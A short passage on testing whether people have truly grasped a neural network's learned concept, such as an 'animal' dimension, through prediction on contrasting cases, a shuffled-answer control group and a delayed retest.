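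A person who has grasped a machine's concept should be able to apply it to new cases without help. The most useful cases are those where applying the concept leads to a different answer from applying the most similar familiar one. For example, someone who understands the network's "animal" dimension from the odd-one-out study should predict a high score for a cage and a low one for certain animals, while someone who has only learned the label will get both wrong. A person who understands the concept should also predict how the activation will change when one thing in the picture changes. Both tests need a comparison group that saw the same examples with the machine's answers shuffled. Repeating the tests some weeks later would show whether people had retained the concept.
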